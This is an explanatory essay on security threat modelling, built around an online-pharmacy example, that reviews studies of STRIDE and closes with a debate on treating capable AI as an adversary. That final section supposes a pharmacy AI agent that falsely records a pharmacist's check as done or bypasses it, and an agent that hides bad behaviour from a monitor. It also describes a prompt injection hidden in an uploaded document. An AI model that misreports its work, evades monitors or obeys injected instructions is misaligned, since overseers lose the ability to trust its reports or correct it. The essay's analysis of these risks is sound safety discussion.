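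Keeping parcels off doorsteps raises the cost of that route by £340, but the cost of the attacker's cheapest option rises by only £140 because he can switch to taking over an account. Schneier gives a similar example with a safe. Paying more to the person who knows the combination makes him harder to bribe. The cost of bribing him rises from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000 because hiring thugs to threaten him is then cheaper.

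Stronger encryption would not affect the cheapest way to attack the pharmacy. Schneier reached the same conclusion about PGP, a program for encrypting email. An attacker would find it much easier to record what users typed than to break the encryption, though users worried about whether their encryption keys were long enough. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which most security failures came from blunders in design and management, and attackers rarely targeted the encryption itself.

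An attack tree can still mislead. The costs are estimates, and the table leaves out any route the developers didn't think of, such as a fake pharmacy website that collects passwords. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, perhaps several times over a few months. The cost per patient can also fall when an attack is repeated. If an attacker spends £5,000 on software that takes over accounts and uses it on 1,000 patients, the software costs £5 a patient. The tree for a single packet doesn't show this, so the pharmacy needs another for bulk theft.

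### Goals, resources, access and patience

The costs in the tree also depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that costs based on hiring help may be wrong for an attacker who can do the work himself, and that his time might be a better measure. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004) say in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* that the defences of internet systems have to start from an assessment of what the adversary can do. Practitioners usually describe a few types of attacker and analyse the system separately for each.

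An attacker's *goal* determines which attack tree matters. A thief wants painkillers, but an extortion gang wants to stop the pharmacy from working until it pays. A jealous former husband may only want to read one patient's records. A thief who plans to sell one packet of painkillers for £300 has no reason to spend £400 getting it, but the resale price is irrelevant to the husband.

*Resources* include money, skill and willingness to take risks. Schneier says someone worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks by people who will risk prison. If a system's only likely attackers are bored graduate students, its designers can usually ignore bribery and blackmail.

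An attacker's *access* may matter more than money. An employee who packs orders already knows which parcels contain painkillers and where they are going. Kohnfelder and Garg admitted that software could do very little against an administrator who turned against his own company. The pharmacy can have one person approve an order and another pack it, so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

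*Patience* is easy to overlook. Suppose the pharmacy keeps each day's backup for 30 days. A thief in a hurry may never touch the backups, but an intruder who quietly corrupts the records and waits 31 days will leave the pharmacy without a clean copy.

These limits keep the analysis from becoming a list of everything an all-powerful enemy might do, but they can be wrong, as was Southern Command's most extreme scenario for Gaza, which had several dozen attackers. A profile also doesn't give the probability of an attack. The pharmacy may know exactly how a jealous husband would get at the records without knowing how many of its patients have a jealous husband.

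### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Practitioners usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The idea goes back to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. As Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Kerckhoffs wanted messages to stay safe even if an enemy stole the cipher, as long as the enemy didn't have the key, the secret setting that sender and receiver share. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

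One reason not to rely on a secret design is that designs get out. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering (working out a design by taking the product apart) as ways this happens. Another reason is that a design is hard to replace. If a pharmacist's password leaks, the pharmacy can change it in a minute. But if the page for approving orders is protected only by a secret web address, every former employee knows the address, and changing it means telling all the current staff. Petitcolas concludes that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace.

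Kerckhoffs also wanted ciphers that people could use without mental strain or a long list of rules. The pharmacy's security should be easy to use too, because busy staff will probably write down a password that changes every week.

The principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas says that designers need only treat it as public while they are creating it. Defenders can still use secrecy, which helped in the two-port example, where the attacker stayed at home because he couldn't research the defender's plans. Hiding a network's layout may also slow an intruder. But when the pharmacy's developers estimate the resources an attack would take, they should assume that learning how the system works takes none, and count any delay from secrecy as a bonus.

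### Catalogues of observed attacks

Even professionals who simulate attackers can misjudge how they behave. In 2013, MITRE ran an exercise in which one team attacked its computers and another defended them. Observers noticed that the attacking team didn't behave like real intruders, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital for cybersecurity pros*. They replaced the team's invented attacks with ones taken from real data, and the exercise produced a basic spreadsheet of what attackers do.

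That spreadsheet grew into ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It divides an attack into "tactics" (the attacker's immediate aims) and "techniques" (ways of achieving them). For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is a technique. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques, 479 more specific variants and records for 178 groups of attackers in the October 2026 version for company networks. That version also includes an AI-assisted break-in to Mexican government systems.

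In *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, Schechter, Ballard and colleagues (2024) show how a company can use the catalogue, using a fictional ankle monitor that warns of strokes as their example. They first build an attack tree from their own ideas. Then they look up which techniques attackers have used against the same cloud software, and search the catalogue for groups that have attacked medical companies. Finally, they compare the two lists. The pharmacy could do the same, and would probably see that real intruders often log in with stolen passwords.

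Schechter and colleagues give high priority to attacks that could work against the system and have happened elsewhere. Attacks that could work but have never happened get medium priority. So do attacks that have happened elsewhere but shouldn't work here, because the company may be wrong about its defences. This ranking is sensible for a pharmacy that faces the same criminals as everyone else. It is riskier for a defender whose worst danger has no precedent, such as Israel before thousands of Hamas fighters invaded in October 2023.

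The records are also incomplete. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) say in *MITRE ATT&CK* that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. To fill gaps, the catalogue includes some techniques that researchers have published but nobody has seen a criminal use. Its original categories mostly concerned stealing information. MITRE added a category for destroying data or disrupting systems only in 2019, after a rise in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A pharmacy that relied only on the earlier catalogue might have prepared for data theft but overlooked ransomware.

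Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Intruders run a command that displays a computer's network settings, but so do staff whose internet connection is down. An alarm on every use of the command would give the pharmacy's security team too many false positives. The catalogue also covers only what attackers do inside computer networks, so it leaves out the parcels on the doorstep.

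### The same pharmacy with a failed disk

Safety engineers would worry about the disk that holds the pharmacy's database. Suppose 2 percent of disks of this model fail each year. The engineers add a second disk with an identical copy, and staff replace a failed disk within a day. The pharmacy now loses its data only if the other disk fails during that day. The chance that one of the two fails in a given year is about 4 percent, and the chance that the other then fails within a day is 0.02 ÷ 365. Multiplying these gives the chance of losing the data, about one in 450,000 a year.

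The calculation uses the failure rate of disks in general, which the manufacturer can measure by running thousands of them. It also assumes that the two disks fail independently, which may be wrong if both came from the same faulty batch. Copies of software are even more likely to share faults. Bellovin (2016) notes that when different programmers write separate versions of a program, their mistakes are correlated because they misunderstand the same things or work from the same faulty specification.

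The second disk hardly helps against an intruder, because if he deletes the database, the system deletes the copy as well. ATT&CK lists a technique in which the attacker overwrites the part of a disk that a computer needs to start, and to the pharmacist the result looks much like a broken disk. But the pharmacy can't use the 2 percent rate to predict how often such an attack will happen, and buying more reliable disks won't make one less likely.

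Testing for attacks also differs from testing for ordinary use. Before launch, engineers might send a website twice the traffic of its busiest Monday. If the site stays up, they have good reason to think that customers won't overwhelm it. An attacker can send a hundred times as much, or find the one search that takes the database a minute to answer and request it over and over. Anderson and Needham compare preparing for ordinary failures to programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, and preparing for attackers to programming Satan's, which gives "subtly and maliciously wrong" answers at the worst possible moment.

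Some engineers reject the distinction. One reader of Felten's post argued that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human adversary, and that he gets the best results by treating every failure as deliberate. This approach can help with complicated software, where rare coincidences do happen and an engineer looking for sabotage may find them first. But it works poorly for the disks. An engineer who treated every disk failure as an intruder's work would see no use in a second disk, since the intruder could wipe both, even though a second disk removes nearly all the danger from ordinary wear.

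### Where each method needs the other

A backup that staff disconnect from the network every night protects a pharmacy against both worn-out disks and intruders, but only if safety engineers and security staff have both worked on it. Safety engineers know how often to make the copy and that someone has to practise restoring it. Security staff ask who can delete it and how long an intruder could wait before attacking.

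Features that keep a service running can also help an attacker. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, so that its cash machines could check the PIN without contacting the bank overnight, when its main computers were busy. Because nothing connected the PIN to the account, a criminal was able to change the account number on his own card to someone else's, type his own PIN and withdraw that person's money without breaking the encryption.

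The pharmacy faces a similar choice when the service that checks doctors' signatures is down. If it refuses all prescriptions, some patients may go without insulin. Suppose the service is down for five hours a year and the pharmacy accepts unchecked prescriptions during that time. A safety engineer would calculate that only about 0.06 percent of prescriptions will skip the check. But a forger who can tell when the service is down will send all his forgeries during those five hours, and one who can knock it offline doesn't have to wait for an outage. The pharmacy could fill repeat prescriptions for insulin during an outage and hold painkiller prescriptions until the check works again.

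Security measures can cause failures too. If the pharmacy locks an account after five wrong passwords, a thief will find it harder to guess the right one. But anyone who knows a patient's email address can lock her out by typing five wrong ones, and she may be running low on medicine.

Failure rates can also help staff recognise an attack. Suppose both copies of the database vanish on the same night. Two disks would fail together by chance about once in 450,000 years. If the pharmacy expects an intruder to wipe its data once in 500 years, an intruder is about 900 times as likely as a chance failure. But if a single controller runs both disks, and controllers of that type destroy everything attached to them once in 1,000 years, an intruder is only twice as likely as a broken controller. The staff should investigate both before they connect the backup, because an intruder who still has access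 could wipe that too.

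## Studies of whether threat modelling finds the threats that matter

A team that has checked every part of its diagram still doesn't know which threats it missed. To find out, researchers give several teams the same system and compare their results with an answer key that experts prepared. These studies mostly use "threat" as Microsoft does, to mean a possible attack, whether or not anyone intends to carry it out.

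Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE, Microsoft's method of searching for six kinds of attack, with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students worked in 14 teams on a system for publishing digital editions of newspapers. They had more training than most Microsoft practitioners get, and project work counted for about half of their course grade.

Ten of the teams analysed a version with no security features. On average, each team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and overlooked 39. About 81 percent of the threats a team reported were correct, but it found 36 percent of those that applied. Teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. The other four teams analysed a version with logins and access controls and did slightly worse: 76 percent of the threats they reported were correct, and they found 31 percent of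 those that applied. Scandariato and colleagues conclude that many threats go undetected.

The best team found 53 of 55 threats and the worst found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, but teams that thought the search was harder did. Most students thought the method was fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. This looks like overconfidence, although nobody asked them to estimate how complete their lists were.

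The answer key came from a published catalogue of attacks, and a threat had to match an item in it to count as correct. A team would therefore have lost marks for thinking of a new attack. Every item also counted equally, so missing a way to slow the website down lowered the score as much as missing a way to steal every subscriber's details. The 36 percent measures how thoroughly the students searched for known kinds of attack, not whether they found the worst ones.

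There is some evidence that STRIDE is better than unaided thinking. The last four teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. At first they assumed that the system would check who its users were. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, logins that expired and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real newspaper. But there were only four teams, and people often improve on a second attempt whatever method they use.

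### Two versions of STRIDE

Analysts can apply STRIDE to each part of a system or to each exchange between parts. Tuma and Scandariato compared the two versions in 2018 with 110 students. About 62 percent of the threats reported by teams working part by part were correct, compared with 58 percent for teams working exchange by exchange. This difference was not significant, but the two groups differed significantly in the share of existing threats they found.

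Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. The figures were 40 percent for the part-by-part version and 43 percent for the other, again with no significant difference. Mbaka and Tuma didn't count overlooked threats, so the replication can't confirm the one clear difference in the original study.

Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equally accurate to within five percentage points. The test didn't show that they were, and they concluded that the versions were not equivalent. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because there were only 22 teams and their results varied so much that chance could easily move the difference between the groups by ten points. The experiment was very unlikely to show equivalence even if the versions were identical.

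The lower accuracy in the replication probably has more to do with the conditions than with STRIDE. Most teams had two members instead of three to five, and they had about half as much time. The markers also counted a threat as wrong if the students didn't describe it properly. One pair listed 70 threats, and the markers counted 7 as correct.

### Considering risk first

Missing most of the threats matters less if a team finds the serious ones. Suppose three of 60 threats could ruin a company. A team that finds 36 percent of the threats at random will miss all three about a quarter of the time. It could improve its chances by deciding what most needs protection before looking for attacks.

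Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, tested this idea at two vehicle companies. One makes trucks and buses, and its participants were experienced in security. The other develops self-driving technology, and its participants were novices. At each company, one team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end, while the other used a version that considers risk first. The truck company, for example, wanted to let drivers update a truck's software from a phone. If the priority is to stop anyone altering the software, the risk-first team follows it from the company's store to the truck, looking for attacks that could alter it, and can skip attacks that would only reveal it or delay its delivery.

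| Company and method | Time used | Correct threats | High-priority threats | High-priority threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck company, ordinary STRIDE | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Truck company, risk first | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Self-driving company, ordinary STRIDE | 7 h | 40 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Self-driving company, risk first | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 15 | 2.6 |

The risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats. Both teams at each company had the same time available but used different amounts. The last column, calculated from Tuma and colleagues' figures, adjusts for this, and the risk-first teams still did better. They didn't find their first serious threats any sooner, because they had to spend extra time on the diagram before searching.

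The risk-first team at the truck company found all four high-priority threats that the other team found, but the risk-first team at the self-driving company missed two of the other team's six. A team that considers risk first can also misjudge what needs protection, and will then search in the wrong places. It may also skip the harmless-looking weaknesses that worry Felten.

Part of the advantage may come from discussing attacks in more detail. In an earlier paper about the truck company alone, Tuma and colleagues (2019) quote the ordinary STRIDE team's note on one threat: "The phone can be hacked." The team hadn't worked out how, and it left 15 of its 27 reported threats this vague. The risk-first team explained how each of its attacks would work.

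The comparison is encouraging, but it involved only four small teams, one for each method at each company. The truck company's risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee. Tuma and Scandariato had helped invent the risk-first method, and Tuma judged which threats were correct and how serious they were, checking doubtful cases with people at the companies. "High-priority" therefore means that the assessors thought a threat was serious, and nobody checked their ratings against attacks that later happened.

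The teams that used ordinary STRIDE also rated the priority of their own threats, which gives a small test of whether they exaggerated. The researchers agreed with 73 percent of the experienced team's ratings and raised another 20 percent, mostly from medium to high. They agreed with only 32 percent of the novice team's ratings and lowered half. The novices seem to have exaggerated, while the experienced team was more likely to underrate a threat than to exaggerate it. With only one team of each kind, the difference could easily be due to the particular people rather than their experience.

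### Assumptions that rule threats out

No team can investigate every possible threat. For the student teams that analysed the newspaper system without security features, an exhaustive list would have contained 214 threats on average. Teams shorten the list by making assumptions, such as that a supplier is trustworthy.

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 analyses of a service that sends invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the analyses and security experts wrote five. The table shows what the assumptions were for.

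| Purpose of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| To exclude a threat | 58 percent | 74 percent |
| To explain why a threat exists | 24 percent | 18 percent |
| To explain a threat's priority | 16 percent | 3 percent |
| Unclear | 2 percent | 5 percent |

About 40 percent of the assumptions were about the system's security features, for example that passwords were encrypted. Only about 9 percent concerned the attacker, even indirectly. One participant assumed that all employees had unguessable passwords because the company had trained them in password management. If a single employee uses her dog's name as a password, an attack that the participant ruled out becomes possible.

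Van Landuyt and Joosen didn't check whether the assumptions were true, so the study doesn't show that people used them to dismiss real dangers. Excluding threats is often sensible, and the experts did it more than the students. But an assumption can hide a mistake, because a threat that the team has assumed away may not be listed at all. If the team lists a threat but ranks it too low, someone else can still question the ranking. Most of the students' assumptions didn't say which threats they affected, so a colleague who discovered that one was false would struggle to work out which threats to reconsider.

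Shostack recommends writing down who is responsible for checking an assumption and what would follow if it were wrong. Israeli officers could have kept such a record for their belief that Hamas wanted calm.

### The trial in New York

Most of these studies ended when the participants handed in their work. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of the 67 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computers, then followed the organisation for another 120 days. None of the 25 had used threat modelling at work before.

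The staff learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. Each person identified the one thing their work most depended on, what that thing needed to function, how those needs could go unmet, and who could cause that. They had an hour of teaching and an hour to apply the method to their own jobs. On average they took 37 minutes to complete the analysis and write a plan.

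The participants proposed 147 security measures in total. By their account, 33 percent were new and 31 percent were improvements to measures the city already had. The remaining 36 percent were already in place. Stevens and colleagues count the first two groups together when they describe 64 percent of the measures as new. Two of the organisation's leaders thought that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they identified, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

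Cyber Command then acted on many of the proposals:

- It installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines that nobody had been watching. The software detected 541 attempted intrusions, and Stevens and colleagues count all of them as blocked.
- It required a second proof of identity for 80 accounts. Attackers tried to take over seven accounts with special powers, and the new requirement stopped them at five.
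- It paid outside researchers to look for flaws in a public website for 24 hours. They found three, which the city fixed.

The study had no control group, and Stevens and colleagues say they couldn't run a comparative experiment in a working organisation, so we can't tell how much of this was due to threat modelling. The city might have installed the monitoring software anyway. Staff who spent the same two hours discussing security without a particular method might have proposed the same measures, since many were standard advice. Thirteen of the 25 said they had learned nothing new about what their work depended on or how it could fail, and seven of those thought the method just rearranged familiar ideas.

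The 541 attempts don't show that the method is a good way to choose which machines to monitor, because anyone who starts monitoring 1,331 busy machines will probably detect some attacks, however they chose them. To test this, Cyber Command would have needed to monitor a similar number of machines chosen in its usual way and compare the results. It also had no count of earlier intrusions on the machines, so nobody knows whether successful attacks became less common. The lead engineer believed that all 541 attempts could have succeeded or put systems out of action without the software, but that is a judgement about what might have happened.

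The five accounts are better evidence of a real benefit. The attackers failed only at the second proof of identity, so they had probably already got past the password and would probably have got in without the new requirement. This doesn't show that the city needed threat modelling to think of such a common precaution, although it had not required a second proof in that part of its network before the training.

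A fairer test would randomly assign departments to threat modelling or to an equally long discussion of security, and give both groups the same attention from managers afterwards. Researchers could then compare the number of successful attacks as well as proposals. Serious attacks are rare, so the test would need many departments or several years.

### Why organisations don't act on the results

A week after the New York sessions, staff had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent tasks, which they worked through in two-week periods. The large Dutch organisations that Sion and colleagues studied rarely had such a system. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) used the same interviews to explain why in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*.

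Lack of time was a common reason. Developers cared about security but had other work, and the person who set a team's priorities might prefer new features. One interviewee said, "our product owner doesn't think that's exciting enough right now". Security staff were also busy with a backlog of risky systems already in use, so they often analysed a design after it had become expensive to change.

Responsibility for fixing weaknesses was another problem. A fix could mean getting help from an outside supplier or reopening another team's decision. Teams also interpreted the same results differently, and sometimes assumed that someone else would deal with a problem.

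Managers could make follow-up compulsory, but many interviewees feared that developers would then do the minimum to comply. One worried that people would stop writing threats down if every entry created an obligation. The example of the New York board suggests that organisations can follow up without these problems, at least while the exercise is new and senior people are interested.

The interviews help explain how good analysis can fail to improve security, but they can't show how often it does. All the interviewees had security jobs, and the product owners might have had good reasons for their priorities. A team that finds 200 threats but can fix only 20 will leave most of them unfixed, even if everyone behaves sensibly.

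### Which flaws attackers use

Records of flaws in published software give a rough idea of how many known weaknesses attackers ever use. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, which would be about 1,400 of those.

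The people who recorded the flaws were listing vulnerabilities, not predicting attacks, so the 1.4 percent figure doesn't mean that they exaggerated. The figure may also be too low, because it can include only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Other flaws may be unused because companies fixed them quickly.

The rate also depends on which flaws attackers choose. If every company fixed the 1,400, attackers would start using some of the others. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed about the same while the total has more than doubled. The number they exploit must have roughly doubled too, so the extra flaws aren't all harmless. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in recorded flaws to AI.

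Companies that can't fix everything have traditionally started with the flaws that could do the most damage. The usual severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and mainly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm that could do. The score doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Many practitioners now also use evidence of real attacks. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and has ordered civilian federal agencies to fix them by set dates.

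Suppose a flaw would cost a company £500,000 if attackers used it against them, and fixing it would cost £2,000 in testing and lost working time. At first the company knows only that attackers exploit 1.4 percent of flaws. If they exploit this one, the company estimates a 5 percent chance of being among the victims. The expected loss is 0.014 × 0.05 × £500,000 = £350, so the repair can wait. If the flaw then appears in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, the possible damage is still £500,000, but the expected loss rises to 0.05 × £500,000 = £25,000, and the company should fix it immediately.

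Some practitioners also use forecasts, because waiting for a known attack can mean acting too late. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an international association of security teams, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Researchers can check these estimates against what happens, which they can't do with an ordinary STRIDE list because it doesn't give probabilities.

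Both the catalogue and the forecasts are based on past attacks, mostly on other organisations. This works well for a company whose attackers use the same flaws against thousands of victims. But a foreign government that wants to break into a particular power station may save an unused flaw for it, and the station's owners could be the first victims. They have good reason to fix severe flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and to plan for an intruder who gets in through a flaw they have never heard of.

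## The argument over treating capable AI as an opponent

The attackers in all of these studies were people. Some researchers think developers should assess a capable AI system much as they would a human attacker, even though they built the system and nobody meant it to do harm.

Suppose the online pharmacy starts using an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. The agent replies to patients, updates orders and books couriers. AI could now play a part in harming patients in three ways:

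- A person could attack with AI. A forger might get a chatbot to write emails that trick doctors into revealing their passwords.
- A person could attack the AI system. A thief might hide an instruction in a document he uploads, so that the agent reads it and sends another patient's painkillers to his address.
- The AI system's own behaviour could be the danger. The agent, under instructions to get orders out faster, might record the pharmacist's check as complete when nobody has made it.

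Nobody disputes that security methods apply to ordinary adversaries like the forger and the thief, but people disagree about whether those methods also apply to the AI agent that skips the check.

Researchers disagree on how to classify capable AI. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. For example, the sender of a message can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the recipient can repeat the calculation to detect accidental corruption. But anyone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a matching checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues treat an AI system with the wrong objectives as a safety problem, like accidental corruption.

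Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describing Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead draw the line according to what the AI knows. If it doesn't know that its action will do harm, they call this a mistake and expect testing and other standard safety engineering to deal with it. If it knowingly acts against its developer's intent, they call this misalignment and describe the AI as the adversary. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even a bias that training has made instinctive. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also lists models that pursue misaligned objectives as a security risk, even when nobody has tampered with them.

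Keeping the cases apart matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many techniques for aligning AI with its developers' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An agent that reliably does what it is told would be more useful to a forger who got control of it.

### The argument from search

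The case for assessing the pharmacy's own agent as if it were an attacker has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A strong search finds rare failures that chance would almost never produce.
2. Capable AI systems search strongly.
3. What they pursue can differ from what their makers intended.
4. Developers should therefore assess them as security practitioners assess attackers.

The premise about rare failures comes from Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, which includes a calculation about the few messages that make a program misbehave. Yudkowsky adds that such failures become likely when something selects for them, whether or not it is hostile.

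Suppose developers reward a system for finding ways to store its observations in less space. They hope it will do science, since a scientific law summarises many observations. But the system could score better by generating a huge stream of data that looks random, then revealing the short key that turns it all into zeros. The developers have overlooked the highest-scoring strategy, but nobody is attacking them.

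AI systems search in two senses. During training, gradient descent adjusts a system's internal numbers, a little at a time, towards whatever scores better. Once trained, an agent may also search, for instance by trying one change after another until a broken program passes its tests.

The system may pursue the wrong goal because developers have to reward what they can measure. The pharmacy's managers want patients to get the right medicine quickly, but they measure how soon each parcel leaves.

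In describing how security practitioners think, Yudkowsky distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper skill of removing the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file of users' passwords, while one with the deeper skill stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still has no password to type in, so the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

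The Alignment Forum's *Security Mindset* describes a tight security argument as one that reaches a meaningful guarantee from a few very certain assumptions. Each extra assumption is another chance to be wrong, but an argument that needs two assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, is still safer than an argument that needs only one that is 80 percent likely.

Yudkowsky applies this to an AI system that might improve itself overnight, unwatched. When someone told him that the system was unlikely to gain power that fast, he answered that a design shouldn't depend on guessing the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened. He would also have operators list what a system may do, rather than what it may not. The pharmacy's agent could then book couriers and send updates, but it couldn't use a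 new ability until a member of staff had approved it.

His most demanding rule is that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail. If the agent would harm patients given the chance, he would say developers should have built a different one, however well the pharmacy guarded the medicine. "Treating AI as an opponent" is therefore a slightly misleading name for his position. He wants developers to examine a design as harshly as an attacker would so that they never have to outwit the finished system.

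### An opponent that its defenders build

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that security is a poor guide to training AI. A burglar exists whatever the homeowner does, but developers choose what an AI system learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can retrain it if they dislike the result. Pope is an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent.

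Pope points out that a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training technique gives an AI system good values 99 percent of the time, gradient descent won't change how it works to defeat the technique, and nothing else in the process is plotting against the developers. The people who trick chatbots into breaking their rules are adversaries, but they are users, and the chatbot itself doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its weak points. Pope also asks readers to imagine a parenting book that applied the security mindset to raising children. He accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he doesn't think the possibility of creating one makes today's training an adversarial contest.

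A safeguard can fail even if, as Pope rightly says, gradient descent has no wish to defeat anyone. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of the pharmacy's agent, and 100 of them learn to skip the pharmacist's check. A monitor catches 99 of those, and she discards them. If she picks one of the remaining 901 at random, the chance that it skips the check is about 0.1 percent. But if she picks the version that dispatches orders fastest, and skipping the check saves the most time, she will pick the one the monitor missed and end up with an agent that skips the check, as she would have without the monitor.

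Shah and colleagues similarly warn that using a monitor to train a system could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Pope's 99 percent is therefore reassuring as long as the selection process doesn't reward the other 1 percent.

A similar dispute concerns whether systems learn the wrong goals. Yudkowsky often compares training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring and produced people who like ice cream. Pope replies that evolution could shape only our genes, which set up the way we learn, while gradient descent acts directly on what a system has learned. In his view, people like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use a second AI model to give the rewards and don't know exactly what it will reward.

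Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same criticism of using evolution as a guide. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They conclude that "You do get what you train for." Their example is that a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

This weakens the comparison with evolution but doesn't remove the problem at the pharmacy. If managers reward early dispatch in training, they may well get a system that aims for early dispatch. The critics are more persuasive about broad values, which human writing illustrates extensively, than about narrow targets that somebody chose because they were easy to measure.

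### Search aimed at something else

A strong search also needn't be directed at the people relying on the system. A chess program searches hard for good moves, none of which involve its owner. Pope uses this point to dispute the idea that a system must *want* whatever its training rewarded. Models like GPT predict human text, but he sees no sign that they look for ways to make text more predictable. Similarly, water flows downhill but doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower.

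Water also shows why the absence of hostility isn't enough for safety. A reservoir above a town will drain through the lowest gap in its dam, so engineers have to worry about that gap rather than the dam's average height. Similarly, an agent trying to shorten dispatch times could bypass a pharmacist's check without any hostility toward the pharmacist, if the check causes delay and the agent has another way to get the parcel out. It could also try many more routes than water can.

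Barnett and colleagues object to treating current models' strange behavior on prompts written to break them as evidence of danger. They see no reason to expect that future systems will face inputs chosen so maliciously. That seems too optimistic for any system open to the public, since some users will always try to break it. But in those cases people are attacking the AI, and their success doesn't show how it behaves when left alone.

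Pope makes the point better with a comparison to nurses. Enough pain or exhaustion could probably make any nurse harm a patient, but hospitals don't treat nurses as enemies, because nurses avoid such situations. Pope would ask whether an AI system moves towards or away from the conditions in which it stops behaving well. If it avoids them, rare failures may stay rare, but if it moves towards them because they help it do its task, random tests will greatly underestimate how often it fails.

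### Theories that fit any evidence

If a system may be hiding its aims, its good behaviour can look like deception. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of arguing this way in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is little evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Recorded incidents are a better test of that claim than the number of pleasant conversations.

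Good behaviour is less reassuring the better a system with harmful aims could imitate it. Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her agent has such aims, and the agent then passes a month of tests that a harmless agent would always pass. She should lower her estimate only to about 9.5 percent if she thinks a harmful agent would pass 95 percent of the time, but to about 2 percent if she thinks it would pass 20 percent of the time. If she assumes 95 percent for every system, even one too limited to keep up a pretence, the argument for suspicion becomes impossible to refute.

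The cookie comparison also has a gap. People dismiss the poisoning theory because they have known many colleagues, almost none of them poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system. Still, Barnett and colleagues have identified a real danger, and both the American analysts who misjudged Iraq and the Israeli officers who misjudged Hamas fell into it.

A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so a logical argument is sometimes the only support available. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy example. That complaint is fair, because a sceptic who rejects every experiment as artificial can't be refuted either. Both sides could fix this by saying in advance what a system of a given ability would do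 if they were wrong.

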